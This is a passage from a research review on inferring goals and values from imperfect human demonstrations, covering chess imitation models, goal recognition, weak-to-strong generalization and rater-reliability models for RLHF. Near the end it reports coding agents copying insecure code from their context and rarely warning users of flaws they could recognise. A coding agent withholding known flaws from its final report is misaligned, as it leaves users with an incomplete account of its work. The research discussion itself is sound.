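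The exact algorithm was fragile, however. The reward collected fell to 8.7 per cent when an otherwise optimal agent chose its actions with some randomness. Averaged over 12 kinds of agent, the exact algorithm reached 71.9 per cent, while the network that started from optimal planning and then adjusted to each agent reached 86.4 per cent. Starting from the assumption that people plan fairly well, then learning something about how they actually plan, was therefore more robust than assuming one kind of planner throughout.

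These simulations were simple, but they are a reason for caution about the chess models. Maia-3 matches more human moves than Maia did, but that alone is no reason to think it represents the players' goals any better.

### Choosing a goal from labelled examples

Imitation can identify goals without a model of planning if somebody supplies examples of each goal. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) does for goals much what David Wu's method does for ranks in Go. It trains one policy for each goal on demonstrations labelled with the goal the demonstrator was pursuing. It then compares new behaviour with what each policy would have done and chooses the goal whose policy fits best.

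A policy cloned from someone's past behaviour can help identify their goal even when they have odd habits. Suppose someone always walks to the grocery shop through a park to the north, although going east first would be just as quick. If they set off to the east today, they are probably going to work. A method that assumes only efficient walking can't distinguish the two destinations, because going east is on an efficient route to both. A policy cloned from the person's earlier trips to the shop gives that first step a low probability, which is evidence that they aren't going there.

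Elhadad and colleagues reproduced this situation in a small grid world. Given between 20 and 40 per cent of a path, their method identified the right goal every time. A method that used reinforcement learning to find the best route to each goal did about as well as guessing.

In another test, there were six possible goals and the demonstrators made unnecessary turns. After 30 per cent of the path, behavioural cloning had an F₁ score of 0.84 and the reinforcement-learning method 0.57, where 1 means every answer is right. When the demonstrators took the shortest path and there were only two or four goals, the reinforcement-learning method was usually slightly better, as one would expect when its assumption is true.

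The same approach could probably separate chess from antichess, since an unlabelled game would soon fit a policy trained on one much better than a policy trained on the other. It might even detect players who lose on purpose, given enough games in which players had admitted to it. But it can choose only among goals for which it has labelled examples, a limitation Elhadad and colleagues acknowledge. It would assign a player with an unfamiliar goal to whichever known goal looked most similar.

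Recognising a goal also doesn't provide a better way to achieve it. If GRAIL were trained on enough recordings of adults trying to pull a dumbbell apart and slipping, all labelled with that aim, it could learn to recognise a slipping hand as a failed attempt. Its own policy for that goal would still slip, whereas Meltzoff's toddlers, who had no labels, pulled the dumbbell apart.

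## What follows for learning human values from imperfect demonstrations?

Nobody can label ordinary human behaviour with the values behind it, as GRAIL's designers could label every path with its goal. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asks in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* whether unlimited data would make up for this. He imagines having unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The task is to work out from the table any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. This is the easy version of the problem because real programs have neither, yet Christiano thinks researchers have made very little progress on it.

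Machine-learning models usually improve by predicting better, but a perfect predictor of a person leads "exactly to human mimicry and no farther". To do better than the person, a program needs a model of the person's mistakes to determine which choices to discard, which is why Christiano calls this model "the main affair". Predictive accuracy can't show whether the model of mistakes is right. In Shah and colleagues' grid worlds, the network that best predicted a short-sighted agent inferred rewards that were almost useless.

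Christiano also doubts that anyone can write a model of human error by hand. People aren't rational agents with added noise, and describing how they depart from rationality may be as hard as describing all their behaviour. If we ask what the human brain optimises, the most likely answer is something like reproductive success, which isn't what people mean by their values. He accepts that simple error models work for narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, but not that they work for designing a city.

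Chess models already outplay their demonstrators by averaging out errors, without any explicit model of mistakes, which qualifies the claim about mimicry. But always choosing the most popular move is a crude model of mistakes, because it treats whatever the minority does as an error.

Another response is to build better models of human error. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues inferred goals from failed plans by modelling how people plan. But their program chose from a short list of goals in a small artificial world, the kind of narrow domain where Christiano already expects success.

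A program could also ask people what they want. Rohin Shah allows for this in his introduction to the essay but still concludes that the program needs to understand human biases, presumably because people's answers can be mistaken too. One reader suggests that when someone's preference is unclear, the program should protect that person's ability to choose, even if this satisfies fewer preferences. That seems sensible, but it wouldn't help when the program is confident that a common mistake is a preference.

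### How values differ from games

Chess sites record results and ratings, but no similar record exists of how well people have lived by their values. A model of human choices would therefore have no ratings to condition on and no results from which to learn what counts as success. Karvonen found that a chess model can learn to estimate players' skill without being given ratings. This probably holds for human choices too, so a model of them may learn to estimate how careful or well informed people are. But researchers would have no ratings to help them find that estimate in the model or tell which end of the scale indicates good judgement.

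There is also no engine to grade people's choices the way Stockfish grades chess moves. The finding that Maia-2 keeps information about better moves while imitating weak players may well carry over to human values, since a model of many people's choices also learns from the wiser ones. But Jiao and colleagues used Stockfish's best moves to extract that information. Some human choices have checkable answers, such as whether a program is secure or a diagnosis is correct, but these mostly concern how to achieve an aim and leave open which aims are worth having.

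When two chess players choose different moves in the same position, an engine can usually identify which is better for winning. But if one person takes a demanding job and another turns it down to live near their parents, both may be choosing well. Averaging over such choices removes minority aims along with errors. Modelling individuals is still useful, but player vectors like Maia4All's mix tastes with bad habits. This matters more for human values than for chess, because no rulebook defines the goal.

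Finally, whole populations can share errors. Players rated 1900 can expose a trap that catches most players rated 1100, but there may be no group whose values are free of a given mistake. In many past societies, nearly everyone accepted slavery. A model trained on their choices could have predicted them well, and taking the majority judgement would have made it accept slavery more consistently. The discouraging findings from games apply best to such errors, because voting strengthens shared errors in any subject.

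Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, put the problem in a simple form. They write the label from supervisor j as

gⱼ = f + eⱼ

where f is the truth and eⱼ is that supervisor's error. Adding any amount h to f and subtracting it from every eⱼ leaves all the labels unchanged. If three people score an essay 6, 7 and 8, it may deserve a 7, with errors of −1, 0 and 1. It may also deserve a 4, with errors of 2, 3 and 4. Disagreement shows how the supervisors' errors differ, but it can't reveal an error they all share.

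Labels known to be correct would settle how to weight the supervisors. For the simple students that Li and Cai study, which are linear in their training labels, the number of correct labels needed depends on the number of supervisors, not on the student's complexity. That is encouraging for tasks where an expert can check some answers, but with values it isn't clear who could supply even a few labels that everyone would accept as correct.

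### Copying the labels or grasping their point

If a strong model already has a good idea of what people want, imperfect labels may be enough to make it act on that idea. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, then trained a much larger model on those labels. The larger model could learn to copy the labels, including their errors, or to do the intended task.

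Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

The ceiling is the accuracy of the large model when it trains on correct answers. The PGR is 0.5 if the supervisor scores 60 per cent, the student reaches 70 and the ceiling is 80.

On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its supervisor was at the level of GPT-2. Students did worst on the preference comparisons that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, the task closest to learning values, where they usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap.

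The chess results fell in between. The models had to find the best first move in Lichess puzzles, and the students learned from 50,000 puzzles labelled with the supervisor's top choice. When the supervisor was only slightly weaker than the student, the PGR could exceed 0.4, but with the weakest supervisors it was close to zero. Some students did worse than the same model with no extra training, so the labels had made them play below their ability. Adding two models of intermediate size between supervisor and student, each labelling puzzles for the next, improved the results.

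Chess was also a favourable case because the chess games these models were first trained on were all by players rated 1800 or higher. The students could have learned good moves from those games, so they may not have needed to learn them from the weak labels. Burns and colleagues warn that abilities beyond any human level may be harder to draw out, because a model can't learn them by observing people.

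In many cases, the students agreed with their supervisor more often than it was right, so they must have copied some of its errors. When the gap between the two models was large, the student's accuracy on the preference task often rose early in training, then fell as the student fitted the supervisor's labels more closely. But larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did.

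Burns and colleagues wanted the student to learn the supervisor's intent without copying its errors. They added a training term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when these contradict the supervisor's labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. Because the method gives more weight to the student's own predictions, it recovers the supervisor's intent only if those predictions match it.

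Researchers have not settled on an explanation for why students don't learn some of their teachers' errors. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes earlier theories in which the student can represent more than its teacher, faces stronger limits on complicated solutions, or stops training before it has absorbed the errors. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) argues that weak labels bring out features the strong model had already learned. Li and Cai show that the kind of error matters as well as its size. In one of their examples, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The student does better when it can't represent the supervisors' largest error. By that reasoning, a simple bias such as favouring long answers would be among the errors most likely to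 persist in the student.

People's errors may also be easier to copy than those of a small model. Burns and colleagues point out that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, so a model that learns from human labels could simply predict the label a person would give.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods recover much more of the gap. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) trains a small network to predict from the weak teacher's internal state whether the teacher's answer is correct, then keeps only the labels rated most likely to be correct. The table shows the share of chess puzzles that students solved after training on the same number of examples.

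| Student | Weak teacher | Unfiltered labels | Trusted labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 6.9% | 27.0% | 35.4% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 6.9% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |
| OLMo2-7B | 28.5% | 37.0% | 41.2% | 52.9% |
| OLMo2-13B | 28.5% | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |

Qwen3-14B solved 38 per cent of the puzzles after training on labels from a teacher that solved 7 per cent, so it can't have been merely copying the teacher. Every model scored zero on this test before training, and the labels probably taught them what kind of answer to give. Qwen3-14B did better with trusted labels than with correct ones, partly because the filter chose more useful puzzles and sometimes kept a good move that the official solution didn't list. For the OLMo2 students, a large gap remained.

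About 95 per cent of the labels that the filter kept were correct. But the filter had learned from puzzles with known solutions, so the method still needs correct answers at an earlier stage. Training a filter to recognise mistaken value judgements would be much harder.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, did without a teacher. Their method searches for a set of labels that maximises

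α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labels) − (number of contradictions)

where P is the probability that the language model gives to label yᵢ for example xᵢ, and α weights the first term. The labels should therefore be easy for the model to predict from one another, without marking two different answers to the same sum as correct. The model then trains on the labels it has found.

The method performed as well as training on correct answers at judging mathematical solutions and spotting common misconceptions. The misconceptions result is relevant to shared errors because the model separated widespread false beliefs from the truth without labels, although its training text presumably also contained many corrections of those beliefs. The method correctly identified which of two blog posts a man had written 80 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for five human annotators.

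The method also did better than crowdsourced labels at judging which of two answers was more helpful and harmless. But the test counted the majority view of four people as correct, while each crowdsourced training label came from one person. The result therefore shows that the method predicts the majority view well, but doesn't show that the model would correct an error most people make.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues also designed a task that they expected the model to fail. They imagined someone who likes poems that mention the sun, and asked the model which of two poems was better. It did no better than guessing, because nothing in the data revealed this taste. A model's existing concepts may cover widely discussed values quite well, but information about someone's personal preferences has to come from that person.

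In April 2026, Anthropic reported progress on learning chat preferences, where results had been poor in 2023, though it used different models and data. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that two human researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked in parallel for five days and reached 0.97. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method also reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding.

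One of the agents' methods resembles what Christiano asked for. It estimates how likely the weak teacher is to be wrong on each example, using features such as the teacher's confidence and whether the strong model gives the same answer, then combines this estimate with the strong model's own prediction. It reached a PGR of 0.78. When the researchers tried the approach on Claude Sonnet 4 with production data, the improvement could have been due to chance. They think the model's initial preferences, as measured, were too weak to correct the labels.

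The agents could submit unlimited attempts and see each one's score, which was calculated from the correct labels. So the search for a good method depended on those labels, even though the student never trained on them. A similar search for methods of learning values would need a trusted score.

### Do models match the quality of their context?

A model can pick up poor behaviour from the text it is given as well as from training labels. Language models learn to continue text as its author might, so careless code should lead them to predict more careless code, much as random moves made Karvonen's chess model play badly.

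*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) reports that Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, wrote more bugs when the prompt included code with subtle bugs, even when the instructions asked for correct code. It wrote fewer after good code, so it was capable of doing better. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) adds that larger versions wrote more correct code overall, but the difference in correctness between clean and buggy prompts grew with size.

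Other tests don't separate the effect of imitation from that of difficulty. In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023), success rates on one benchmark fell from 41–55 per cent to 3 per cent or less when the code to be completed contained a potential bug. Faulty code may be harder to turn into a working program. *Coding in a Bubble?* (2026) found a smaller effect in GPT-4o and other models, which succeeded 23 per cent less often, in relative terms, when adapting code that didn't fit its new setting than when writing it from scratch.

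*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, November 2026) provides the best evidence on recent models. It reports tests of five coding agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 20 tasks from real software projects. Each task came in two versions that differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. With insecure code nearby, the share of secure solutions fell by an average of 35 percentage points. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91 to 42 per cent.

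So current models still match their context, though perhaps not in the way Karvonen's did. His model seemed to infer that the player was weak and then played worse in general. In a second experiment, Sun and colleagues had agents write web applications next to existing ones. They found that insecure existing applications did little harm if the kinds of flaw they had couldn't arise in the new one. The agents were apparently copying particular patterns, rather than inferring that the programmers were incompetent and writing worse code in general.

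When asked to review their own insecure code, three of the agents identified the specific flaw in 70 per cent of cases. In a separate continuation of the conversation, Sun and colleagues asked the agents why they had written the code that way, and 77 per cent of the explanations cited similar code in the project. These explanations may not describe what caused the choice. Still, the agents could often have avoided the flaw, and their final messages rarely warned the user about it.

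A pattern in existing code may be a convention the programmers want others to follow or a mistake they would want fixed. The agents often treated mistakes as conventions. Telling them to be careful with existing code made them copy flaws less often, but in the web application tests it also made them benefit less from secure examples. The warning made them rely less on existing code without making them much better at distinguishing conventions from mistakes.

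A model's own earlier mistakes can have a similar effect. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models made more errors on long tasks when their history contained errors, and that asking them to check their work didn't fully prevent this. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) later summarized the effect as independent of model size and absent when models reasoned before answering. But Sun and colleagues' agents also reasoned and still copied, so reasoning doesn't prevent every kind of copying.

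### Raters of differing expertise

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually pools many people's comparisons as if they all came from one person. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes a version of the Boltzmann model in which each rater j has a separate reliability βⱼ:

P(rater j prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βⱼ · (r(A) − r(B))))

If A's reward is higher by 1, a rater with β = 2 prefers A 88 per cent of the time, and a rater with β = 0.5 prefers it 62 per cent of the time. The method can therefore give more weight to reliable raters. But according to the review, using a single β per rater assumes that the rater is equally reliable in every context, and a doctor may judge medical answers well and legal ones badly.

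The formula also has trouble when raters have different aims. Suppose eight raters always prefer the shorter of two equally accurate answers, and two always prefer the longer one. If β can be negative, two explanations fit the data equally well. Either shorter answers are better and the two raters are reliably wrong, or longer answers are better and the other eight are reliably wrong. Trusting the majority settles the question, but it treats the two raters' different taste as a lack of skill.

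*PEBS* (2026) adjusts separately for how each rater uses the scoring scale, since some rarely give high scores. It points out that pooling everyone fits an average rater who matches no real person. The adjustment removes one source of confusion, but someone who gives low scores because they care more about accuracy than others do may need something other than a scale correction.

Choosing raters by their personal characteristics looks unpromising. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) used raters' demographics and psychological and behavioural traits to predict how inconsistent they would be. In two datasets, these characteristics explained too little of the inconsistency to justify screening or weighting people by them. Inconsistency seemed to depend on the combination of person and topic. These results don't rule out weighting raters by their performance on questions with known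 answers, which measures expertise more directly.

Whether disagreement counts as an error also depends on the raters' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) separates raters who apply the designers' judgement on their behalf from raters whose answers are evidence about some further question. A rater who disagrees with the designers has made a mistake in the first role, but the disagreement may be informative in the second. The paper contrasts a 2022 OpenAI project, which filtered raters by agreement or other measures of quality, with an Anthropic project, which mostly didn't filter raters and let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit.

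Raters with different specialities could in principle complement one another, as the demonstrators in Kim and colleagues' arithmetic experiment did. But their method needs an upper limit on how far each person falls short, and there is no agreed way to set that limit for value judgements.

### Comparisons and corrections

People can often recognise good work that they couldn't produce themselves, such as a poem, so their comparisons can teach a program to do better than any of them could. Sun and colleagues' agents similarly recognised most of the flaws they had just introduced. If people are like this too, their judgement on reflection contains information that their ordinary behaviour lacks.

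Corrections are even more specific. A chess player who takes back a move after seeing the refutation marks that move as a mistake by their own standards. Learning from corrections requires assuming that they usually improve on people's first choices. This is a much weaker assumption than a full theory of human irrationality, and it is probably right in everyday cases.

But comparisons and corrections contain errors too. Burns and colleagues give the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code, which no person could check reliably. The annotators in the blog-post task never contradicted themselves, yet they were right only 60 per cent of the time, so consistency is a poor sign of accuracy.

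Optimisation can then make a common error worse. Suppose 70 per cent of raters prefer a fluent false answer to a clumsy true one. With β = 1 for everyone, the formula gives the false answer a reward 0.85 higher than the true one. A program that imitates the raters' choices would pick the false answer 70 per cent of the time, but one that maximises the inferred reward would pick it every time. Adding more raters who make the same mistake only makes the estimate of 0.85 more precise.

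Asking people to correct their judgements helps if someone can show them what they missed, such as the reply that refutes a chess move. Similarly, a rater can learn that a fluent answer is false by checking a source. When people disagree about values, there may be nothing equivalent to show them.
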